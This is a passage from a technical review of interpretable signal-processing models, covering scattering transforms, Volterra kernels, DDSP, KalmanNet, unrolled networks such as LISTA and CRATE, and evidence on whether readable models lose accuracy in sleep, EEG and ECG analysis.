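If good filters are known in advance, an engineer can leave them out of training altogether. Stéphane Mallat took this approach in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2012). His scattering transform is built like a convolutional network but has no learned weights. Its filters are wavelets, short oscillations that are all stretched or squeezed copies of one shape. Writing ∗ for filtering, the first two layers compute

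S₁ = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

S₂ = ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ

Here ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets and φ is a low-pass filter that averages over a chosen stretch of time. The bars mean taking the magnitude, which leaves the slowly varying strength of the band.

If a 1,000 Hz tone gets louder and softer five times a second, the wavelet at 1,000 Hz picks it out, and the magnitude of the result follows the rise and fall. Averaging over a full second then flattens this to a constant, so the tone appears steady in S₁. S₂ captures the fluctuation by applying a second wavelet, at 5 Hz, before averaging. Each number in this output therefore corresponds to two frequencies, one for the tone and one for its fluctuation. The relative timing between bands is lost, so two tones that swell together give much the same values as two that swell alternately.

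The main attraction is a guarantee about small distortions. Suppose a one-second recording of a 3,000 Hz tone plays 1% too fast, which moves the tone to 3,030 Hz. In a finely resolved spectrum, the two versions have practically nothing in common. A wavelet at 3,000 Hz might be several hundred hertz wide, so it responds to both tones almost equally. Mallat proved a general version. If x′ is the signal x with its time axis slightly warped, then, apart from a term for abrupt changes in the warping,

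‖S(x) − S(x′)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (largest shift / averaging time + largest stretch)

He also proved that adding noise never changes the output by more than it changes the input. Trained networks rarely have either guarantee. As Zeghidour and colleagues point out, Joakim Andén and Mallat showed in 2014 that mel spectrograms have similar stability, which may help explain why they are hard to outperform.

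Averaging discards information by design, which suits classification but not systems that have to rebuild the sound. For those, *ISAC* (2025) offers a learnable filterbank that stays invertible throughout training, so the filterbank itself loses no information.

The guarantees cover the features, not the classifier trained on them. A classifier with large weights can still turn a small change in the features into a different answer. It can also use the wrong features, as happened with the music classifiers that took scattering transforms as input and relied on inaudible sound below 20 Hz. That problem was easier to investigate because each scattering feature belongs to a known frequency band, which researchers can weaken.

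In 2013, Joan Bruna and Mallat reported an error rate of 0.43% on handwritten digits with scattering features, against 0.53% for a trained convolutional network. Fixed features did less well on more varied pictures. In 2015, Edouard Oyallon and Mallat reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the best trained networks were above 90%. Oyallon and colleagues later fed the output of a scattering transform into a trained ten-layer network. This combination roughly matched a fully trained 18-layer network on the much larger ImageNet collection, but most of its processing was opaque again.

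### Volterra kernels

A scattering transform fixes its nonlinear step in advance. A Volterra series lets training choose the nonlinearity, within a form that engineers can analyse. It extends a linear filter with weighted products of samples:

y[n] = Σ h₁[k] · x[n−k] + ΣΣ h₂[k,l] · x[n−k] · x[n−l] + …

The weights h₁ form an ordinary filter. Each entry of h₂ is the weight on the product of two samples. A filter that squares the signal, for example, has h₂[0,0] equal to 1 and every other weight equal to zero.

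A second-order Volterra system has something close to a frequency response. When the input contains two tones, the products can create only a constant, the doubled frequencies, and the sum and difference frequencies. A two-dimensional Fourier transform of h₂ gives the strength of each. An engineer can therefore predict the response to any input, which is rarely possible for a nonlinear network.

The difficulty is the number of weights. With 100 taps and duplicates merged, the linear part has 100 weights, the second-order part has 5,050, and a third-order part has 171,700.

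In *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, Tarafdar (2026) expresses Volterra kernels in terms of wavelets and combines them with learnable ratios of polynomials. One of his networks estimates temperature and water vapour at different heights from microwaves emitted by the atmosphere. It has 528 parameters for temperature and 384 for water vapour. On 28,052 unseen profiles from all kinds of weather, its typical errors were 1.15 K for temperature and 0.61 grams per cubic metre for water vapour.

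He also reports an R² of about 0.99 for this network, which may be less impressive than it sounds. Air temperature falls by some 70 K over the first 10 km. If the calculation pools all heights, a fixed average profile that was typically wrong by 5 K would score about 0.94. The errors in physical units are more informative, and they are impressively small for a network with so few parameters.

In sound and texture classification, Volterra layers performed about as well as ordinary fully connected layers that had more parameters, so the structure again did little to reduce accuracy. Adding a filterbank that works at several scales raised accuracy on 20 classes of everyday sounds from 22% to 82%, though 22% is a weak baseline. Tarafdar's largest designs are less clearly transparent. One that outlines tissue in brain scans has 4.52 million parameters, including attention modules. Its coefficients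 still belong to known scales and directions, but no engineer could follow how millions of them combine to mark a lesion.

### A synthesiser with a network at the controls

Differentiable digital signal processing, or DDSP, applies the same idea to producing sound. Jesse Engel and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2020. They had a network control a simple synthesiser instead of outputting samples itself. "Differentiable" means that a training program can calculate how each of the synthesiser's settings affects the sound, and use this to adjust the network.

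The synthesiser adds up harmonics, which are sinusoids at whole multiples of a pitch f₀:

x[n] = A[n] · Σ cₖ[n] · sin(φₖ[n])

The phase φₖ advances at k times the pitch, A is the overall amplitude, and the shares cₖ add up to one. A second part passes random noise through a filter that changes over time, to imitate breath or the scrape of a bow. An optional third part adds the echo of a room. This structure is fixed, and the network learns to set the amplitude, the shares and the noise filter from moment to moment. In the main version, a separate pretrained network measures the pitch.

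A user can plot every setting against time and edit it. Doubling the fundamental frequency f₀ raises a melody by an octave, and removing the echo gives a dry recording. A network trained on a violin can take pitch and loudness from a singer and produce the same tune with the sound of a violin. The user still can't see why the network produces particular harmonics for a given note.

Engel and colleagues compared DDSP with WaveRNN, a network that generates sound one sample at a time, on recordings of single notes. Both received the same pitch and loudness curves. DDSP's pitch was off by an average of 0.02 semitones and WaveRNN's by one semitone. The comparison favours DDSP, since its synthesiser plays whatever pitch it receives, while WaveRNN has to learn to do so. That design also makes DDSP in this form poorly suited to sounds such as a bell's, whose frequencies are not whole multiples of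 one pitch.

The settings describe exactly what the synthesiser does, but they don't necessarily show how the original sound was produced. For example, a pitch of 200 Hz whose first three harmonics have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives exactly the same sound as a pitch of 100 Hz whose first six harmonics have shares of 0, 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.1. But raising the first harmonic strengthens an existing 200 Hz tone in the first description and adds a new 100 Hz tone in the second. Similarly, a note that fades slowly may come from a slowly falling amplitude or from a short note in a room with a long echo.

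This ambiguity also makes it harder to train a network to recover a synthesiser's settings from its sound. With two identical oscillators, the settings (200 Hz, 300 Hz) and (300 Hz, 200 Hz) sound the same. A network that minimises its average error may predict the average, 250 Hz for both, which sounds different. Ben Hayes, Charalampos Saitis and György Fazekas showed in 2025 that such symmetries account for much of the difficulty. Their network produces one of the possible answers instead of an average, and it matched the sounds of a full-featured synthesiser better than earlier methods. The user gets working settings, but not necessarily the ones the musician used.

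### A Kalman filter with a learned gain

Engineers have used the Kalman filter since the 1960s to track quantities that they can measure only imperfectly, such as the position of a vehicle. At each step, the filter predicts the new position from a model of the motion and then corrects the prediction:

estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

The gain K sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the measurement. In the simplest case, it is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement noise. If P is 4 and R is 1, the gain is 0.8. With a prediction of 10 metres and a measurement of 12 metres, the estimate is then 11.6 metres.

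Calculating the gain requires knowing how noisy the sensor is and how reliable the motion model is, and engineers often lack this information. KalmanNet, which Guy Revach, Nir Shlezinger and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the model and the correction formula but uses a recurrent network to set the gain from recent changes in the measurements and estimates. An engineer can read the prediction, the measurement and the gain at every step, and can therefore tell whether the sensor or the model caused a jump in the estimate, but cannot see how the network computes the gain. Unrolled networks similarly keep the steps of a known algorithm and learn some of its quantities.

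Revach and colleagues tested the design on recorded movements of a wheeled robot, estimating its position from noisy speed measurements. Their published errors correspond to roughly 13 metres for KalmanNet, 19 for a conventional Kalman filter and 100 for an unconstrained recurrent network. The unconstrained network had to learn from limited data how speed adds up to position, a relation built into KalmanNet.

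A conventional Kalman filter also calculates the uncertainty of its estimate, which many users need as much as the estimate itself. KalmanNet does not calculate this uncertainty, but its gain contains information about it. After the correction, the error variance is (1 − K) · P, which equals K · R when the gain is optimal. In the example, both expressions give 0.8. Itzik Klein and colleagues used relations of this kind in 2022 to recover error estimates from KalmanNet. Their results were similar to the ordinary filter's when the motion model was right and more accurate when it was wrong.

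The recovery works only if the learned gain is close to optimal. If the network learns a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the formula K · R gives an error variance of 0.5, but the real variance is 0.5² · 4 + 0.5² · 1, or 1.25. The tracker is less accurate, yet its reported uncertainty is lower. To notice this, an engineer would have to compare the reported errors with real ones on test data.

It also requires R, which KalmanNet was meant to do without, and measurements that cover everything the filter tracks. The robot's sensors measured only speed, so the engineer can calculate the uncertainty in its speed from the gain, but not the uncertainty in its position. Yehonatan Dahan and colleagues, in *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2025), likewise conclude that recovering the errors takes knowledge that tracking does not need. They instead run the network many times with randomly varied weights and use the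 spread of the answers as the error estimate. This method doesn't require R, but it gives up the formula that linked the uncertainty to the gain.

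## Building layers from the steps of a known algorithm

Unrolled networks extend the idea behind KalmanNet to algorithms that repeat the same step. Each repetition becomes a layer, and training sets some of its parameters. In *Algorithm Unrolling*, Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) argue that engineers can read such a network as an algorithm with optimised parameters, and that this largely overcomes the opacity of ordinary deep networks. How far this holds depends on how much of the algorithm can change during training.

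### Recovering a sparse signal

Most unrolling research starts from sparse recovery. Many signals combine a few patterns out of a large collection, as a piano chord combines a few of 88 notes. Let each column of a matrix H be one pattern, and let s list the strengths of the patterns. The recording is then x = Hs plus noise, and s is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The task is to find s from x. There are usually more patterns than measurements, so many different s fit the recording equally well, and the preference for few active patterns selects one of them. The usual method is to minimise

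½‖x − Hs‖² + ρ‖s‖₁

The first term measures the mismatch between the recording and the signal that s would produce. The second is a constant ρ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it pushes small coefficients to zero.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, minimises this objective by repeating two operations. A gradient step of size μ changes s in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. A soft threshold T then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount β, and sets those smaller than β to exactly zero:

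s ← T(s + μHᵀ(x − Hs)), with β = μρ

T(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − β, 0)

Suppose there are two patterns, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a noiseless recording contains only the first, at strength 2. Then the recording is x = (2, 0), and the correct strengths are s = (2, 0). With μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1.

ISTA starts from s = (0, 0), so the whole recording is still unexplained. Multiplying the recording by Hᵀ measures how well it matches each pattern, which gives 2 and 1.2. ISTA halves these values to (1, 0.6), and the threshold reduces them to (0.9, 0.5). This first iteration lowers the objective from 2 to 0.68.

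The second coefficient should be zero, but it is positive because the two patterns overlap. The next iteration gives (1.2, 0.48), and the second coefficient doesn't reach zero until the tenth. The estimate settles at (1.8, 0) instead of the true signal, (2, 0), because the objective penalises large coefficients. The objective is 0.38 at (1.8, 0) and 0.40 at the true signal, so minimising it doesn't recover the signal exactly.

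### From iterations to layers

In 2010, Gregor and LeCun turned ISTA into a network. Multiplying out the brackets in the iteration gives

sₖ₊₁ = T(W¹x + W²sₖ)

W¹ = μHᵀ, W² = I − μHᵀH

This is the usual form of a network layer, with T as the nonlinear function. (The encoder of a sparse autoencoder has almost the same form as one such step starting from zero.) In the example, the rows of W¹ are (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), and the rows of W² are (0.5, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.5). *SC-VAE* (2023) calls W² the mutual inhibition matrix. The two patterns overlap, so the −0.3 entries make each pattern suppress the other when it is active.

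Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of layers and learned W¹, W² and the thresholds through training. In their network, LISTA (learned ISTA), all layers share the same values, while in many later versions each layer has its own.

LISTA's designers wanted speed more than transparency. According to Monga and colleagues, LISTA reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated form of ISTA. *Onsager-corrected deep learning for sparse linear inverse problems* (2016) describes a test in which LISTA needed 16 layers to reduce the error energy to about 0.03% of the signal energy, while approximate message passing, another iterative algorithm, needed 25 iterations.

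The two-pattern example shows how training can save iterations by replacing the algorithm's step with a shortcut. If the rows of W¹ are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and W² and the thresholds are zero, a single layer outputs exactly (2, 0). Each row now responds only to its own pattern. With more patterns than measurements, no matrix can separate them all this cleanly.

### Four degrees of freedom

Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, sort unrolled networks into four designs, which differ in how much training may change.

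The most restricted design learns only the solver's settings, such as its step sizes. *Slack-Free Deep-Unfolded Combinatorial Optimization Solver for Inequality Constraints* (Hagiwara, Arai and Takabe, 2026) applies it to knapsack problems, where the task is to pack the most value within a weight limit. Training chooses one step size per iteration, and each keeps its meaning from the original algorithm. In sparse recovery, H would also stay in the formula, so an engineer who replaced a sensor could insert the new H without retraining.

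Shlezinger and colleagues call this design fully interpretable and describe its intermediate results as gradual refinements of the answer. The learned numbers are easy to read, but the refinement need not be gradual. In the example with the thresholds set to zero, two gradient steps of sizes 0.625 and 2.5 lead from (0, 0) through (1.25, 0.75) to exactly (2, 0). The same steps in the opposite order also end at (2, 0), but they pass through (5, 3), where the mismatch is seven times as large as at the start. A training loss that depends only on the final output is the same for both orders.

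LISTA belongs to the next design, which also learns the parameters of the objective. A learned threshold still shows how large a coefficient must be to remain nonzero after a given layer. But each layer may now have its own objective, so Shlezinger and colleagues call the interpretability "structural here rather than global". Even this description can overstate the interpretability if training chooses W¹ and W² separately. In ISTA, W² is symmetric because any two patterns suppress each other equally. A learned W² without this symmetry does not correspond to an ordinary gradient step on any squared mismatch. An engineer also can't simply insert a new H, because the trained weights already incorporate the old one.

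A third option keeps the classical step and adds a correction from a small network:

sₖ = step(sₖ₋₁) + Δ(sₖ₋₁, x)

Shlezinger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that divides transmission power among interfering radio links. The algorithm computes a weight w for each link, and a network changes it to aw + b. If a is 1.1 and b is 0, the network has raised the weight by 10%. An engineer can record these corrections, see where they are large, and switch them off to restore the classical step, but can't tell from the numbers why the network made a particular correction.

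The least constrained design puts a neural network inside each iteration. DeepSIC, for example, is a radio receiver that separates symbols sent by several users at once. The classical method estimates each user's symbol, uses the estimates to subtract the other users' interference, and repeats. DeepSIC replaces the subtraction and estimation with small networks. Each network outputs a probability for every symbol the user might have sent, so an engineer can check the estimates after any layer, but the weights have no known meaning. The outputs can be read as symbol estimates partly because each iteration was trained in turn to estimate the symbols.

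Researchers who use this design sometimes acknowledge the problem. In *Physically Interpretable Multi-Degradation Image Restoration via Deep Unfolding and Explainable Convolution*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2025) repair photographs damaged by rain, noise and haze at the same time. They write that earlier unrolled methods give each iteration a physical meaning, but that how the networks inside process features and make decisions remains "largely a 'black box'".

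Gao and colleagues' remedy is an "explainable convolution", in which a mask adjusts the filter weights to suit each image. The mask shows which weights the network strengthened for an image, but not why. They also replaced some of the algorithm's explicit formulas with additional networks because this improved the results, but it takes the design further from the algorithm that was supposed to explain it.

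### One task for all four designs

Shlezinger and colleagues compared the four designs on robust principal component analysis, which splits a table of numbers into two parts. One part has low rank, meaning that a few columns determine all the others, and the other part is sparse. In footage from a fixed camera, for instance, the background is nearly the same in every frame, while passing cars cover few pixels. The researchers simulated tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, with a low-rank part of rank 5 and a second part in which 10% of the entries were not zero. Each network had ten iterations:

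| Design | What training chooses in each iteration | Trainable numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Solver settings | Two step sizes and a threshold | 30 |
| Objective | The same settings and the transform that makes the second part sparse | 30 plus ten transforms |
| Correction | The same settings and a small convolutional network that adjusts the updates | About 3 million |
| Network inside | A small convolutional network in place of the transform, with the same settings | About 10 million |

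They measured the error in the low-rank part after each iteration. When the networks received the exact description of the problem, all four reached roughly the same error within ten iterations, while the classical solver needed more than 100,000 to converge. The two designs with millions of weights therefore had no clear advantage over 30 readable numbers, and took more computation per iteration.

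The designs performed differently once the researchers supplied a noisy description of the problem. The network with the learned objective did clearly best because it could correct the description. The design with networks inside started from the faulty description and had difficulty moving away from it. All four designs still outperformed the classical solver.

The researchers tuned the classical solver for its final error, so its first ten iterations are a weak baseline for comparison. The simulated tables also fit the assumed model exactly, which favors the design with only 30 numbers. Real footage would fit less closely, and the noisy test covers only one way a model can be wrong.

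How the researchers trained the networks also affects how far the intermediate results can be trusted. They first trained the iterations one at a time, so that each had to produce a good estimate, and then trained the whole network together. For the 30-number design, this worked better than training on the final output alone, which performed poorly.

### What a convergence proof adds

An engineer can prove that ISTA reaches the minimum of its objective, but the proof no longer applies once training has changed the weights. Chen, Liu, Wang and Yin worked out what learned weights must satisfy in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018). They showed that if LISTA's estimates approach the true signal as layers are added, and there is no noise, then under mild conditions

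W² − (I − W¹H) → 0 and β → 0

In the example, ISTA stopped at 1.8 because of its threshold, so the thresholds have to shrink for the estimate to reach 2. The condition on the matrices means that a layer should leave a correct answer unchanged. If s is correct, then x = Hs, and a layer with no threshold outputs (W¹H + W²)s, which equals s for every s only if W¹H + W² is the identity matrix.

Chen and colleagues therefore set W² to I − W¹H from the start. Each layer then computes

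sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ + W¹(x − Hsₖ))

The layer again compares the recording with what the current estimate would produce, and W¹ converts the difference into a correction. This form is easier to interpret than free matrices and has fewer weights to learn. For signals with few enough active patterns, some choice of weights guarantees

error after k layers ≤ ηB·e^(−ck) + Cσ

where η is the largest allowed number of active patterns, B limits their strength, σ limits the noise, and c and C are positive constants. Each extra layer multiplies the first term by the same factor. If c were 0.5, for instance, ten more layers would make it about 150 times smaller. The second term stays, because more layers cannot remove the effect of noise.

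Later work further reduced what training has to learn. Liu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an engineer can compute W¹ from H without training data, by making each row respond as little as possible to the other patterns. Training then only has to choose step sizes and thresholds. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, studied convergence to the minimum of the objective instead of the true signal. They proved that a large class of networks with free weights can converge to this minimum only if their last layers are ISTA with learned step sizes.

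Chen's bound holds for every signal that meets its conditions, including rare ones that a test would probably miss, whereas a test score is an average. Requiring few active patterns also rules out the ambiguity that makes reconstructions unstable.

But the bound guarantees only that good weights exist, and Shlezinger and colleagues warn that ordinary training may not find them. An engineer would have to check whether the trained weights meet the conditions. The guarantee also depends on H being correct and the real signals being sparse enough, which only measurements can establish.

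Safeguarding avoids the first problem. After each layer, the program checks whether the new estimate meets a criterion for progress, and if it doesn't, takes a classical step instead. This protects against bad weights however the network was trained, but requires some extra computation. The checks also give the engineer a record of where the learned layers failed.

Another kind of theoretical result bounds the gap between the training error and the expected error on new signals from the same source. For a family of unrolled networks, Schnoor, Behboodi and Rauhut derived a bound proportional to √(P·log K/n), where P is the number of learned parameters, K the number of layers and n the number of training examples. All else equal, a network with a hundredth of the parameters has a bound ten times smaller. This supports designs with few learned parameters, but like a test score, the bound doesn't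 cover signals from a different source.

### Does layer k still perform step k?

Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, measured how a trained LISTA behaves between its first and last layers, which none of these results shows for a typical trained network. They used greyscale photographs of 1,024 pixels and a collection of 1,228 random patterns. They ran ISTA for 10,000 iterations on each photograph to get the right answers, then trained a ten-layer LISTA on 32,000 examples to produce those answers. The network's matrices contain nearly 28 million numbers.

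LISTA's final output was very close to the right answer, but its intermediate layers did not approach that answer step by step. The distance to the answer stayed almost the same until the last layer, where it fell to nearly zero. The value of the objective followed the same pattern, and the estimates became hardly any sparser between the first layer and the ninth. The output of layer 5 therefore cannot be interpreted as the fifth of ten successive improvements. Hadou and colleagues suggest that LISTA could have found the solution in just two layers.

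They then trained a second LISTA with a constraint on every layer:

average distance after layer k ≤ 0.95 · average distance after layer k − 1

This network's estimates improved gradually and were equally accurate at the end. Ten reductions of 5% leave 60% of the original distance, so the constraint is weak, and the ordinary training loss must still have accounted for most of the accuracy. When the researchers left the first layer unconstrained, its output was further from the solution than the starting point was. They concluded that an unconstrained layer moves in a largely arbitrary direction.

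The constraint also made the network more robust. Hadou and colleagues added noise to the photographs and recomputed the right answers. The constrained network's error grew slowly with the noise, while ordinary LISTA's error was larger at every noise level and grew faster. Adding noise during training without the constraint did not give the same benefit. The irregular path through the layers thus made the network less robust as well as harder to interpret.

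This is strong evidence about one kind of LISTA, in which the matrices could vary separately. Hadou and colleagues note that this freedom was already known to harm convergence, so Chen's coupled form might behave better. In another experiment, a five-layer network filled in the missing centres of face photographs. The versions with and without constraints behaved similarly, as measured by how far each layer's image was from the original.

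The constraints apply on average, so a layer can still make a particular estimate worse. If each layer independently meets its constraint 95% of the time, a ten-layer network meets all of its constraints in about 60% of cases, and a 50-layer network in about 8%. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves that later layers shrink the errors that earlier ones introduce, so the estimates still end up within a limited distance of a solution. An engineer can therefore rely on the estimates to improve overall, but not at every layer.

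Unrolling did make the problem easier to find. Each layer of LISTA outputs a list of pattern strengths, so the researchers could compare each list with the right answer and calculate the objective for it. The hidden activations of an ordinary network can't be compared with the right answer this directly.

### The white-box transformer

Yi Ma's group has applied unrolling to transformers. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduces their design, CRATE. A transformer for images cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. The group started from an objective for the whole set of tokens, Z, and derived the layers as steps that should improve it:

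maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

R is the coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to store the tokens to a given precision. It is large when the tokens spread out in many directions. Rᶜ is the total coding rate of the tokens within several learned low-dimensional subspaces. The last term counts the nonzero entries in the tokens. The objective therefore favours tokens that are spread out overall, compact within each subspace, and sparse.

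Each layer first applies a form of attention, which should lower Rᶜ, and then an ISTA step, which should make the tokens sparser. Training sets the subspaces and the patterns for the ISTA step. If the derivation is right, an engineer knows the purpose of every layer before training begins.

The group measured compression and sparsity at each layer. They report that the untrained network did not optimise these terms effectively, that training made the layers much better at doing so, and that deeper models tended to do better. The sparsity measure worsened at the last layer, which they attribute to an extra linear layer for classification.

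Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found an error in the derivation of the attention step. Rᶜ is a sum of terms ½log v, where each v is at least 1 and measures how far the tokens spread in one direction. The derivation uses the approximation

log v ≈ (v − 1) − ½(v − 1)²

but then drops the first term. A step that lowers only the second term has to increase v. Suppose v rises from 1.5 to 1.6. The second term falls from −0.125 to −0.18, as intended, but log v rises from 0.41 to 0.47, so the tokens become less compact. To confirm this, Hu and colleagues stacked 12 of these attention steps with random subspaces and random tokens. Every step raised Rᶜ.

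They also measured the whole objective in complete networks, on small photographs, with the sign reversed so that lower values are better. Before training, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. So the layers partly improved the objective, as designed, even though the attention step worked against it. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step provides some of the compression.

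As training went on, the measure rose at nearly every layer. Hu and colleagues compared the combined measure at the same layer before and after training, while Ma's group looked at compression and sparsity separately and asked whether they improved from one layer to the next. Both results could hold, because a trained network could start from a worse value and still improve it from layer to layer. Even so, training the network to classify pictures did not improve the objective from which its layers were derived. Hu and colleagues suggest that too much compression discards information the classifier needs.

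Their variants of CRATE further weaken the case for the derivation. One reverses the sign of the attention step so that it does compress the tokens. Another rearranges the step's output matrix. The published CRATE replaces that matrix with freely learned weights, which improves accuracy but departs from the mathematics. The objective followed much the same pattern across layers in all of these networks. A falling objective is therefore poor evidence that each part works as derived, because it also falls when the attention step has the opposite of its intended effect.

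The objective may still be useful. Across networks trained with different settings, it predicted performance on new pictures better than several standard measures did, and adding it to the training loss improved accuracy. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) starts with existing transformer architectures instead of deriving the layers from an objective. It adds constraints during training that encourage each layer to lower a chosen objective, much as Hadou and colleagues did with LISTA.

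## What inspectable designs cost and whether people can use them

CRATE's designers gave up part of their own derivation because freely learned weights were more accurate. Many engineers assume that a more readable model will always be less accurate, which Rudin (2018) calls a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin's main claim is that deep networks are often no better than simple models such as logistic regression when the data's features already mean something, as a person's age does. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. One of her example models uses three if-then rules and predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. For images, she makes the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability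 without losing accuracy. Raw signals are more like images, since a single sample means little by itself.

Rudin's theoretical argument is that a finite dataset may permit many models with nearly the best accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Rudin admits that this model may be hard to find. A large set also doesn't guarantee that one exists, because even a billion networks with a million weights each could all be unreadable. D'Amour and colleagues treat the same abundance of near-equal models as a danger.

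*ECGomics* (2026), a paper on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), takes the opposing view. It describes deep networks as more accurate than expert-chosen features, which miss hidden patterns, but also as needing much more data. *Electroencephalography for early Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a review of brain recordings, likewise says that inherently transparent models often underperform on complex signals.

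Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose that the error rates after training on n recordings are

feature-based model: 0.20 + 1/√n

free network: 0.15 + 5/√n

With 400 recordings, the feature-based model has a 25% error rate and the network 40%. The two are equal at 6,400 recordings, and at 40,000 the network is ahead, with 17.5% against 20.5%. People who hold the opposing view expect signals to behave this way. Rudin in effect argues that, with good features, the error remaining with unlimited data is about the same for both models, so the simple one never falls behind. Both sides expect simple models to do well on small datasets, but they disagree about large ones.

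The Rashomon argument also gets weaker with more test data if "nearly equal" means too close to tell apart. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points on 400 independent test recordings, but only 0.2 points on 40,000.

### Sleep scoring with features and with networks

Sleep technicians divide a night's recording into 30-second periods and assign each to one of five stages. In *Do Not Sleep on Traditional Machine Learning*, Van Der Donckt, Van Der Donckt and colleagues (2022) automated this with standard features, such as the power in each frequency band. They computed 1,048 features for each period from brain, eye and muscle signals, using several windows around it. They then trained a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees on these features.

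The table shows macro F1, a version of the F1 score that gives all five stages equal weight:

| Collection | People | Scored periods | Better feature-based model | Best deep network trained on the same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-EDF SC-20 | 20 | 42,230 | 0.809 | 0.809 |
| Sleep-EDF ST | 22 | 42,756 | 0.795 | 0.786 |
| MASS SS3 | 62 | 59,317 | 0.817 | 0.847 |
| Sleep-EDF SC-78 | 78 | 195,168 | 0.775 | at least 0.779 |

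The features matched or slightly beat the networks on the two small collections and did worse on the two larger ones, as the opposing view predicts. But they fell behind most clearly on MASS, which has less than a third as many scored periods as SC-78, so the amount of data can't fully explain the difference.

The comparison wasn't equal. Van Der Donckt and colleagues took the networks' scores from other papers and did not tune their own models. Most of the networks did not receive the muscle signal, which added 0.001 to 0.008 to the feature-based scores. They also ran no statistical test, because most of the other papers don't give results for each person. Differences below 0.01 therefore don't show which approach is better. In their summary, they claim to surpass the state of the art on SC-20, but the lead is only 0.001, and the leading model was trained on 58 other people, while the model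 it beat was trained only on SC-20.

Van Der Donckt and colleagues also question whether such small differences matter, since two human scorers agree on only about 83% of periods. Their doubt seems right for the smallest gaps, but less so for the 0.03 gap on MASS.

Their logistic regression is easier to inspect than a network, and its inputs have a physical meaning, but the model as a whole is still hard to follow. It is not simulatable, because it has 1,048 weights for each of five stages, or 5,240 in total. Many of the features also overlap, so a weight's sign can depend on which other features are in the model, as in Lipton's flu example.

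Features do less well at finding arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in the same kind of recording. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep networks quickly overtook hand-made features at this task.

### Brain and heart recordings

The best-controlled recent comparison concerns EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* tests six foundation models, which are large networks trained on many recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. It compares them with a baseline that uses the logarithm of the power in five frequency bands and is fitted on the same data. None of the six models beat the baseline at recognising emotions or imagined movements.

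In this part of the test, the researchers kept the networks fixed and trained only a probe on one layer. When they retrained all the weights, just 5 of 30 combinations of model and task improved by more than twice the variation between random seeds. This result fits poorly with the view that networks perform best once they have enough data, although data from other tasks may be less useful than labelled examples of the task itself.

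In *EEG-FM-Audit*, Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) tuned every model separately, which makes their comparison fairer than most. Well-tuned models trained only on the task sometimes matched or beat the foundation models with far fewer parameters. Those smaller models can be opaque too, so the result is evidence that good performance doesn't always require a large model, but it doesn't show that interpretable models perform as well.

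ECG research provides better evidence for free networks. *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* tested a network that estimates people's ages from their ECGs. The researchers paired people of the same real age whose estimates were wrong in opposite directions, one more than eight years too old and the other more than eight years too young. Three doctors tried to pick the one with the higher estimate. Over 134 pairs, their majority vote was not significantly better than chance, and feedback didn't improve their accuracy.

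If experts can't see what a network uses, they will have trouble defining it as a feature. But the doctors worked by eye, and a program that measures every ECG interval to the millisecond might have done better.

Some designs keep the deep network and make only its last step readable. *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026) combines predictors from deep networks in an additive model and reports no loss of accuracy. A doctor can see how much each predictor contributed, but not how the deep networks computed it.

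Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a network that sorts EEGs from intensive care into six patterns, including seizures. It compares each new recording with stored examples, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities. It was significantly more accurate than the black-box network it was compared with, but it started from that network's trained weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an inspectable design could reach the same accuracy without them.

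Barnett and colleagues say their explanations match the network's reasoning perfectly, which is true of the final sum. But the similarities in that sum come from 1,275 numbers that a deep network computes, so a doctor learns that the network treats two EEGs as similar but not in what respect.

For speech and radio, most of the comparisons in earlier sections are between neural networks whose designs are constrained to different degrees. For example, SincNet's readable first layer did not reduce accuracy, but its later layers were as opaque as before. No known set of a thousand features would let logistic regression transcribe a spoken sentence.

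### The price of building and analysing

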